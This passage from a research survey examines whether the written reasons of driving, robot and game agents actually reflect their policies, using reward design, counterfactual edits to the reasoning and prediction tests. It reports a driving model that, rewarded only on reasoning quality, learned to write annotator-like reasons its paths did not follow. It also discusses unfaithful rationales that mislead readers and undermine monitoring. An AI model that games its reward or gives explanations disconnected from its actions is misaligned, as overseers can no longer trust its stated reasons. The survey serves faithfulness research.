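Suppose two of the model's four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The average is 0.5, so with β = 1 each successful attempt has a weight of 0.37 and each failed one 0.13. The reward applies to the reason and path together, so training does not need to pass a signal back through the chosen words, a step that was impossible in Thought Cloning. But a single reward for the pair cannot show whether the reason or the path was at fault.

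The reward has three parts.

| Reward | Computed by | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality (0 to 5) | A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 | The model's reason with the annotated reason, given the latest images |
| Agreement (0 or 1) | A program with fixed rules | The behaviour stated in the reason with the predicted path |
| Path quality | A formula | The path with the human driver's, with penalties for collisions and jerky motion |

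To compute the agreement reward, the program translates the predicted path into basic moves, such as braking gently or steering left. It then identifies the intended behaviour from the model's stated reason. The reward is 1 only if the moves match this behaviour in both speed and steering. If the program finds no recognizable decision in the reason, the reward is 0.

The researchers tested these rewards on the small model. Path error in the next table is the average distance between the human driver's path and the model's most probable attempt, so it is higher than the best-of-six error above.

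| Training | Path error | Reasoning score | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the critic's score for the reasons rose by 45%, but the reasons matched the paths less often than before. The model had learned to write what the annotators would write without driving accordingly. Anyone who judged it by its explanations would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

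Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 and brought the paths closer to the human driver's. The improvement in the paths probably depends on the first reward. The annotated reasons describe what the driver did, so once the model's reasons resemble them, a path that follows the model's reasons will also resemble the driver's. The researchers did not test the agreement reward by itself. The path-quality reward mainly reduced close encounters.

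The reasoning and agreement scores measure what the model was rewarded for, so they would rise even if the model had only learned to satisfy the critic and the rules. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) made a more independent check in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasons given by Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reason had not changed or had become worse. The sample is small, but it suggests that better driving did not always come from better reasons.

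### Why agreement is weaker than faithfulness

None of the three rewards depends on whether the cause the model states affected the path. For example, if the model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows, the agreement program checks only the slowing. It would give the same reward if the model had written "slowing for the speed bump". The reasoning critic compares the stated cause with the annotator's reason.

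A model that brakes whenever the car ahead brakes could therefore earn full marks for both reasoning and agreement, as long as it recognized the pedestrian as the kind of cause that annotators mention. The model could also reach agreement in two ways. It could learn to drive as its stated reason describes, or it could learn to predict from the images how it will drive and describe that. The path depends on the stated reason only in the first case.

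Agreement between the stated action and the actual one is still useful. A passenger who reads "slowing" can rely on the car to slow, and a monitor could stop the car before a dangerous manoeuvre, as with Thought Cloning's Precrime Intervention. But these uses depend on the stated action rather than the stated cause.

Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They divide a model's output into a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a path, and check five links, such as whether the justification fits the scene. All five links must hold in a faithful model, as they define it. Passing these checks does not prove that a model is faithful, because it can produce consistent text while computing its path in some other way.

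Their full definition of faithfulness requires the scene to affect the path only through the words, so that replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" always produces a right turn. No practical car could meet this standard with short reasons, since the word "stop" does not give the distance to the stop line. A more realistic requirement is that the path should change appropriately when the stated reason changes, even if the images also affect it.

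Foutter and colleagues trained a network called Pinocchio to judge the five links and used its judgements as a reward for their own driving model. On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of that model's outputs were consistent overall, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The path error rose slightly, from 4.17 m to 4.32 m.

They then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of them, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. In at least 13% of the scenes, therefore, the car reacted to a hazard without giving an appropriate reason. Path and reasoning both responded, and the reason matched the reaction, in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of about five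 scenes against three. Gemini, the language model that judged the responses, had also added the hazards and labelled Pinocchio's training data.

Answering questions about causes correctly does not guarantee suitable driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on which objects affected a car and what would happen if the scene changed. It also compared predicted paths with reference paths for changed scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, answer accuracy did not correlate significantly with path accuracy, although a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

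### Changing the written reason

Researchers can test whether a path depends on the reason by changing the reason, keeping the images the same, and seeing whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The researchers say the two models are otherwise the same.

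Each model first wrote its own reason for a scene. The researchers then deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed its decision in one of three ways. For example, a language model might rewrite "nudge left" as "nudge right". Rewording a reason can shift the path even if the meaning stays the same, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. If a changed decision moved the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 m, they would attribute 0.6 m to the change in meaning.

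The table shows average results in metres for 349 real driving events. The last row shows how far each path moved when the researchers blanked the camera images.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
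| Decision negated by a template | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether some normal text was present than on what the text meant. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested ORION on another dataset. Rewriting ORION's decision to the opposite moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, while the supervised Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten one. If the two versions differ only in reinforcement learning, that stage made the path depend more on the words. Still, the largest effect was about a fifth of that from blanking the cameras.

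Although a false reason can push the car off its path, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The images and the car's motion probably already contain most of the information in the original reason. If so, the reason can influence the path but seldom determines it.

Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, because even a car that followed its text exactly might change its path only slightly when the text changed. A nudge to the left and a nudge to the right, for example, may end less than a metre apart. Ignoring a false reason can also be good driving, since a car should not speed up towards a pedestrian when its text is wrong. But a path that stays the same when the reason changes is poor evidence that the reason explains the path.

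Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the direction stated in each unaltered reason matched the side on which the path ended. It matched in 66 of 74 cases for AutoVLA, but in 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, both about the rate expected by chance. The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because their training labels include brief nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its lane. On a curved road, the endpoint may then reflect the bend more than the nudge. NVIDIA's agreement program would be more likely to detect such a nudge because it examines the moves along the path.

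AutoVLA's results show that a path can match the stated decision without depending much on it. Its paths usually went in the stated direction, but changing the stated decision moved them only a little. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left, even if neither affected the other.

In a further test, the researchers edited the video to erase the object a model had cited, then had the model generate a new reason and path. In their new reasons, the models no longer treated the erased object as present, but their paths did not always match those reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

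### A robot arm that follows its written reasoning

Written reasoning can have a much larger effect when it contains information that is missing from the images. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a short text before each group of movements. All ten tasks in their main test take place in the same scene, so the camera image does not show whether the arm should turn on the stove or move a bowl. The model can get this information only from its instruction or its own text.

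The researchers replaced the names of objects in either the instruction or the model's reasoning and ran 600 trials for each condition. The success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points when only the reasoning contained the wrong objects. When the instruction contained the wrong objects, the model also wrote its reasoning about them, and the success rate fell by 85.8 points.

They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model would have written for the right one. This restored 47.8 of the lost points and improved performance on all ten tasks. The result is strong evidence that the arm's movements depend on the text, because the inserted reasoning was the only input that still named the correct goal. It does not show that every statement in the text matters, because the test changed which object the arm should handle and not the reason for handling it.

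Wrong reasoning did less damage in the researchers' other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. This may partly explain the weaker effects in driving. A camera image already shows the red light and the car ahead, so a sentence about them gives the path predictor little new information.

### Game agents and players' spoken thoughts

The players' spoken thoughts in *Game-TARS* are a more direct source of reasoning than Alpamayo-R1's labels. During pretraining, the agent learns from this speech to produce thoughts only occasionally, between stretches of action, and reinforcement learning later refines them. The agent also uses these thoughts to condense its memory of long episodes. If a thought such as "the key is in the cellar" is the only remaining record of a discovery, later actions may depend heavily on it, since the current screen does not show the key.

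*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent for the open-world game *Genshin Impact* that also combines perception, reasoning and action. Its developers prepared a separate set of reasoning data and tested the agent's reasoning in new games as well. Good play by such an agent would not show how much people's spoken thoughts had contributed. An experiment in *Game-TARS* measures the value of occasional thinking, but not the value of using speech as its source. To measure the value of speech, researchers could train the same agent twice on the same recordings, once with the players' own words and once with thoughts that a language model wrote afterwards.

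## Testing whether an explanation reflects the agent's policy

Researchers can test a driving model's written reason by rewriting it and seeing whether the predicted path changes, because the model uses the reason as an input when it predicts the car's path. This test would not work for the Frogger explainers, because the policy never receives their sentences and rewriting one could not change the agent's moves. Researchers have to change the situation the sentence describes instead, or measure whether the sentence helps people predict what the agent will do.

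### What a separate explainer can know about the policy

The case against reading these sentences as reports on the policy has two premises.

1. When the explainer produces a sentence, it receives only the state and the action.
2. The explainer learned from people who had not seen the policy's workings, and nothing else in its training depended on the policy.

It follows that the sentence gives no further information about the policy to someone who already knows the state and the action. If φ stands for the policy's weights, the conclusion is

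p(e | s, a, φ) = p(e | s, a)

Given the state and the move, the probability of the explanation e does not depend on φ (conditional independence). Two policies that make the same move in the same state will therefore get the same explanation with the same probability, however differently they work.

The sentence can still tell a person who cannot see the board that there is a car. The move also reveals a little about the policy, since it rules out every policy that would have gone left. But anyone who saw the board and the move could learn both things without the sentence.

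The second premise would fail if annotators watched one agent play hundreds of games and described a habit they noticed, because the explainer could then learn the habit from their descriptions. The Frogger players explained their own moves, so they had no opportunity to notice an agent's habits. The Ms. Pac-Man researchers deliberately broke the premise by building their labels from the agent's value estimates.

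### Two frogs that move right

Suppose the frog is in column 5, with a car directly to its left and a free square to its right. Two agents normally move up, but agent A moves right whenever a car is directly to its left, and agent B moves right whenever it is in column 5, regardless of the traffic. Both agents therefore move right in this state. The explainer receives the same board and action for both, and produces "I moved right because there was a car on my left". This is true of A but false of B, which moved right because it was in column 5.

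An observer who considers A and B equally likely learns nothing from it. If the explainer gives this sentence a probability of 2/3 in this state, then

P(A | sentence) = (0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.5

Changing the board separates the two agents immediately.

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Column 5, car on the left | Right | Right |
| Column 5, no car | Up | Right |
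| Column 6, car on the left | Right | Up |

Real agents are rarely this predictable. Suppose that, without the car, A still moves right 10% of the time and B does so 90% of the time. Reading more sentences about the original move would leave the probability that the agent is B at 0.5. If the observer instead removes the car and sees the frog move right, that probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

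### If the explainer receives internal features

Some explainers receive more than the state and the action. For example, Kim and colleagues' driving explainers generated sentences using the controller's image features. The first premise is false for these explainers, so two policies can get different sentences for the same move.

Even if the explainer also received the internal activity of agent A or agent B, training might not teach it to use that information. The annotators' sentence for this state mentions the car in both cases, so the explainer achieves the lowest loss by ignoring the difference between the agents. The argument would no longer prove that the sentence is uninformative, but researchers would still have to show that it is informative.

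Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, avoid this problem by not using human explanations. Their agent plays text adventures such as *Zork*, where the game describes each scene in words and the player types commands. As it plays, the agent stores facts in a graph, for instance that the egg is in the nest, and its policy assigns attention weights to them. A program picks the facts with the highest weights and puts them into sentence templates. When the agent takes an egg, the explanation might be "egg is interactable".

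Two agents that attend to different facts will get different explanations for the same command. But these explanations depend on attention weights, which may not identify what caused the action. Peng and colleagues also produce longer explanations that link an action to later steps in the game. They use a language model trained on transcripts of human play to select the steps a person would be likely to take. Human expectations therefore influence the explanation again, even though nobody wrote any reasons.

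### If the agent and people share reasons

A car is dangerous to the frog whether a person or a program controls the frog, so an agent may well avoid cars for much the same reason as a human player does. The sentence about the car would then be true, but the reader's grounds for believing it would come from what they already knew about the agent. A reader who was 90% sure that the agent avoids cars would still be 90% sure after reading the sentence, because the explainer would produce the same sentence for an agent that doesn't avoid them.

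This assumption can easily fail in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work which found that trained agents use the opponent's position to locate the ball. Importance maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to track everything that matters. A person who plays Pong would say "I moved up because the ball was high", and an explainer trained on such sentences would give the same reason even if the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle.

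Blüml and colleagues built a collection of altered Atari games to expose such shortcuts. In their version of Pong, the opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road much as the frog does, one version stops all the cars. Most of the changes should not make the game harder for a person. Yet every type of agent they tested scored significantly lower across about 30 altered versions of 17 games. People adapted far better in a study with 128 participants.

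A lower score alone is not enough to identify the shortcut, since a network may also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. But in either case, the agent depended on something a person would not have given as a reason.

### If the sentence helps people anyway

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People use rough ideas about the minds of other people, and even of pets, to explain their behaviour, and these ideas are useful for planning.

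According to the argument from missing information, a reader who has taken in the whole state and knows how people usually explain such moves would gain nothing from the sentence. But real readers overlook things, so a sentence that points out the car may help them predict agent A, which will go up once the car has passed. The same sentence will mislead them about agent B. Because the sentence does not identify the agent, researchers have to measure its usefulness separately for each one.

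The two frogs also show why Milani and colleagues warn that trust is unfounded when a rationale has no connection to how the agent decides. A reader convinced by the sentence about the car will trust A and B equally and wrongly expect B to look out for cars in column 6.

### Changing what the sentence cites

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) developed an intervention test for claims based on saliency maps. The test can be adapted to sentences, such as those explaining the frog's actions.

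1. Turn the sentence into a claim that could prove false. "I moved right because there was a car on my left" becomes "without that car, the agent would be less likely to move right".
2. Remove the car from the game and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the policy on both states and compare the probabilities of moving right.
4. Make a similar change that the sentence does not mention, such as removing a distant car, and measure its effect too.
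5. Repeat this for many states and sentences.

Suppose the probability of moving right is 0.9 in the original state, 0.2 without the nearby car and 0.85 without the distant one. Removing the nearby car lowers it by 0.7, while removing the distant car, which serves as the control, lowers it by only 0.05. If both effects were 0.05, the explanation would fail the test. The control, which is not part of Atrey and colleagues' procedure, shows whether the agent responds to the nearby car in particular or to any change on the board.

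The first step excludes many explanations. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. A Frogger explanation about wanting to be "more centered" is similarly hard to disprove, although a researcher could at least check whether the agent moves towards the centre from other positions.

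Researchers have rarely tested whether their explanations reflect the agent's policy. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Researchers tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, so observers concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels. A saliency map did highlight the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not follow it. The map was therefore not evidence that the agent had learned a general rule about tunnels, and the agent may not have learned one. The experiment measured changes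 in the map, but a test of a natural-language explanation should measure changes in the agent's moves directly.

### What an intervention can miss

Some changes affect more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, which the table applies to testing the frog.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels but not the game | Blurring the car |
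| Semantics-preserving | The game but not the relationship under study | Mirroring the whole board |
| "Fat-hand" | Other relevant features as well | Moving the frog elsewhere |

Blurring or painting over a car, as the object saliency method does with objects in Ms. Pac-Man, can create a picture the game would never produce. The network may then respond to the strange picture instead of the missing car. Removing the car from the game itself produces a cleaner picture, but the resulting traffic may still be unlike anything in training.

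In Pong, a false explanation could pass a test. A researcher might test "I moved up because the ball was high" by lowering the ball and letting the game continue. The opponent's paddle would follow the ball down, and the agent, which watches that paddle, would move down too, so the explanation would seem correct. To separate the two causes, a test must move the ball while holding the opponent still, as in the version by Blüml and colleagues.

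A true explanation can also fail the test if two conditions would each produce the action on their own. Suppose agent C moves right if there is a car on the left or if it is in column 5. When both are true, removing the car doesn't change the action, so the researcher would have to move the frog to another column first. Object saliency can miss two ghosts blocking one corridor for the same reason.

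Even a clear result supports only part of the explanation. If removing the car stops the frog from moving right, the car influenced the move, but the test doesn't show why. The agent may have been avoiding a collision, or the car may have been a sign that a gap was about to open on the right.

### Predicting the agent's next move

An explanation that tells people something about the agent's policy should help them predict its moves, so the prediction test compares how well they predict with and without it. Researchers call this simulatability. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a simple comparison is unfair because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, "I am about to go right" lets anyone predict the move without learning why the agent makes it.

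Their test was designed for language models that answer questions, but it can be applied to the frog in four steps.

1. Show readers a state and ask them to predict the agent's next move.
2. Show the same state with the explanation and ask again.
3. Show only the explanation. If readers can predict the move from it, the explanation "leaks".
4. Calculate the improvement between steps 1 and 2 separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results.

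In symbols, the score is

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₀ is the average improvement for the explanations that don't leak and LAS₁ is the average for those that do. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the move. For these, readers get 60% of the moves right without the explanation and 95% with it, an improvement of 0.35. For the other 20, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, a change of −0.05. The overall improvement is 27 percentage points, but LAS is only (0.35 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.15, because the 20 non-leaking explanations count as much as the 80 leaking ones.

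Leaking is normal and does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of people's explanations leaked the answer for a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% did for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In the second task, a program acting as the reader predicted 99.97% of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, but the LAS was just 4.3 percentage points.

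The results suggest that BLEU, the word-matching score that researchers used for Frogger, Ms. Pac-Man and the self-driving car, is a poor measure of how explanations affect the reader's accuracy. Two of the models had almost the same BLEU score, 19.5 and 19.4, but the first model's explanations lowered the reader's accuracy by 15.8 points after the adjustment, while the second model's raised it by 4.3.

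Human ratings did not follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People who rated the Frogger sentences may also have favoured those that restated the frog's move, but nobody has checked this.

Hase and colleagues mostly used a language model as the reader because using people would have taken too long. When three of the researchers acted as readers for 600 examples, their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29). A study of explanations meant for laypeople should therefore include some of them as readers.

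### What the prediction test can miss

Agents A and B make the same move whenever a car is next to the frog in column 5. If the test contains only such states, readers who believe the sentence about the car will predict B perfectly. The test must also include states where the possible reasons lead to different moves, such as column 5 without a car. In effect, this combines the two tests, because the researcher changes the situation and asks readers to predict the result.

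*Understanding Your Agent* includes a case in which predictions were right for the wrong reasons. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one agent followed a fixed route and ignored the victims. Given samples of the agent's moves, a language model predicted the next move correctly in 13 of 20 cases, but it never identified why the agent made it.

An explanation can also identify an agent's goal correctly but be of little help in predicting its next moves. When an agent that cleared rubble and rescued victims immediately was one step from its goal, explanations based on a decision tree identified the goal in all 20 cases. The language model predicted only 40% of the next moves, however, because explaining a goal the agent has just reached provides little information about what it will do afterwards.

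Researchers should also record how confident people are in their predictions, because explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An agent's rationales could have the same effect, creating the unfounded trust that Milani and colleagues warn about.

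### Experiential Explanations: tracking the sources of reward

Alabdulkarim and colleagues, whose team includes Mark Riedl from the Frogger studies, write that rationales "do not guarantee faithfulness". Their alternative, Experiential Explanations, uses information from the agent's training instead of human sentences. While the agent learns, the researchers train an extra network called an influence predictor for each source of reward. For a source c, such as the stairs or the goal, the predictor learns the value

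U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles the Q-learning rule, except that each predictor uses only the size of the rewards from its own source, regardless of whether they are good or bad. If a robot loses 10 points on the stairs, with γ = 0.9 and no slipping, the stairs predictor gives 10 for the step onto the stairs, 9 for a step that leads next to them, and 8.1 for the step before that.

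When a user asks why the robot went down instead of up, a program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's values along them. If the influence of the stairs is clearly higher on the upper route, the program fills in a template to produce "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". It leaves out sources with similar influence on both routes. The words "fear" and "feels" come from the template and do not describe anything in the agent.

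In the study with 81 participants, one of two kinds of coloured object in a grid was dangerous. The researchers decided which kind only after each participant had predicted the agent's route, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Participants then predicted the route in two new rounds. Of those given natural-language explanations, 86% were right both times, significantly more than the 55% of those given no explanation. Natural-language explanations also did better than heat maps and Q-values, but those differences were not significant.

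This is a good prediction test in one respect, because the explanation was about an earlier round and could not simply name the next move. But people needed to learn which colour the agent had been penalized for touching, and that fact about the rewards would help them predict any agent that had learned well from the same rewards.

The predictors are also less closely tied to the policy than they seem. The maximum in the formula makes the stairs predictor estimate how soon a robot heading straight for the stairs could reach them, whatever the real robot would do. Suppose one robot goes down to avoid the stairs, and another, trained on the same rewards, goes down out of habit. If both explored the grid thoroughly and would take the same two routes in the simulation, they would get nearly the same explanation, which is the problem of the two frogs again.

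Alabdulkarim and colleagues measured faithfulness by combining the predictors' values and checking how often the resulting best action matched the agent's. They matched 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. The explanations may therefore be more reliable where a reward is near. However, a matching action does not prove that the agent chose it for the stated reason.

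The researchers also tried the method in Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*, with 15 predictors for achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Here the predictors learned from the agent's own behaviour, which ties them more closely to the policy. Their combined values differed from the agent's value estimates by only about 3% over nine test runs. This shows that the predictors had learned well, but a close match was to be expected because the separate rewards add up to roughly the total that the agent learned to estimate.

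The method requires designers to divide the rewards into meaningful sources and train the predictors alongside the agent, so they cannot add predictors to a finished agent without its training data. They also need a simulator to work out what would have happened on the other route.

### Putting a decision tree into words

*Understanding Your Agent* trains a decision tree to imitate the agent and uses a language model to put the tree's conditions into words. The method needs only the agent's states and actions. To make the tree imitate the agent more closely, the researchers let the tree act on its own, add the states it reaches and the actions the agent would take there to the training data, and train the tree again.

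The tree could differ between the two frogs. After enough varied games, A's tree would check for a car on the left and B's would check the column, so the language model would receive different conditions for the same move. This is consistent with the argument from missing information, because the explanation now depends on how the agent acts in many other states.

The researchers tested a similar situation in their search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in 20 rooms. Some agents did this as soon as they found rubble or a victim, some explored every room first, and some followed a fixed route. The researchers picked states in which the first two strategies would lead to the same move, and chose states at random for the fixed route. They then checked how often an explanation identified the right strategy. Each figure is based on 20 cases.

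| Agent's strategy | Given the tree's conditions | Given samples of moves | Given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and rescue at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, the language model predicted that the agent would clear rubble and rescue victims immediately, as a sensible person might. Its predictions were therefore often right for agents that did so and almost always wrong for the others. The ten participants in a user study also expected this behavior. They found it useful to ask the system follow-up questions when the agent explored first, but not when it did what they expected.

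Zhang and colleagues developed the method further in 2025 and added a prediction test with 29 participants. Each person saw part of an agent's route and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none. If people were right 50% of the time without an explanation, they would be right about 80% of the time with one. The tree-based explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's.

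The odds of a correct prediction were also about 14 times as high with tree-based explanations as with explanations based on samples of moves. This gap is larger than the one between tree-based explanations and no explanation, which suggests that the sample-based explanations made people's predictions worse. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the sample-based ones. Some recognized that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might have been true of another agent. This is strong evidence against substituting preferences for a prediction test.

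Participants also could not reliably detect invented facts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent such errors rather than rely on users to find them. The evidence for better prediction would be stronger with a control for leakage, since an explanation that names the room an agent is heading for can reveal its next move.

The main weakness of explaining an imitation instead of the agent is that the imitation can predict the agent's moves while relying on different information. In ordinary games of Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are closely related, so a tree that checks the ball could predict the agent's moves about as well as one that checks the paddle. Only altered games would show which tree reflects the agent's policy. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that users should not assume causes where an explanation provides only correlations.

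The method also needs a structured description of the state and cannot work directly from images. For their automatic comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used agents with handwritten strategies, so they knew the true reasons for the agents' actions. But a handwritten strategy is probably easier to turn into a tree than the policy of a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not guaranteed to represent how the agent decides.

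### Training explainers to pass a test

If a test produces a score, researchers can train an explainer to raise it. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to explain agents, with a reward that reflects how people judge explanations. They report that both people and language models predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of competing methods. This is more direct than training an explainer to copy annotators, as long as the explainer does not earn its reward by revealing the decision.

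Hase and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding explanations that helped a reader predict the answer and penalizing those that leaked it. In one case, the share of explanations that leaked the answer fell from 86% to 75%. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

Rewarding a model for relying on its own written reasoning is also difficult. Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train directly for a causal link between the words and the action, because verifying the link requires changing the words and observing the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an attempt to base a reward on such changes. The reward did not make the model's reasoning more faithful, nor did it strengthen the dependence it was meant to increase.

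The researchers' explanation is that disturbing the text mostly measures whether the model needs some reasoning to be present, much as AutoVLA's path depended on having normal text. A model can get the reward by depending on the text being there while ignoring its content. They recommend controlling for content, for example by comparing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and repeating the training several times. In their experiments, three runs with the same reward differed more from one another than the different rewards did.
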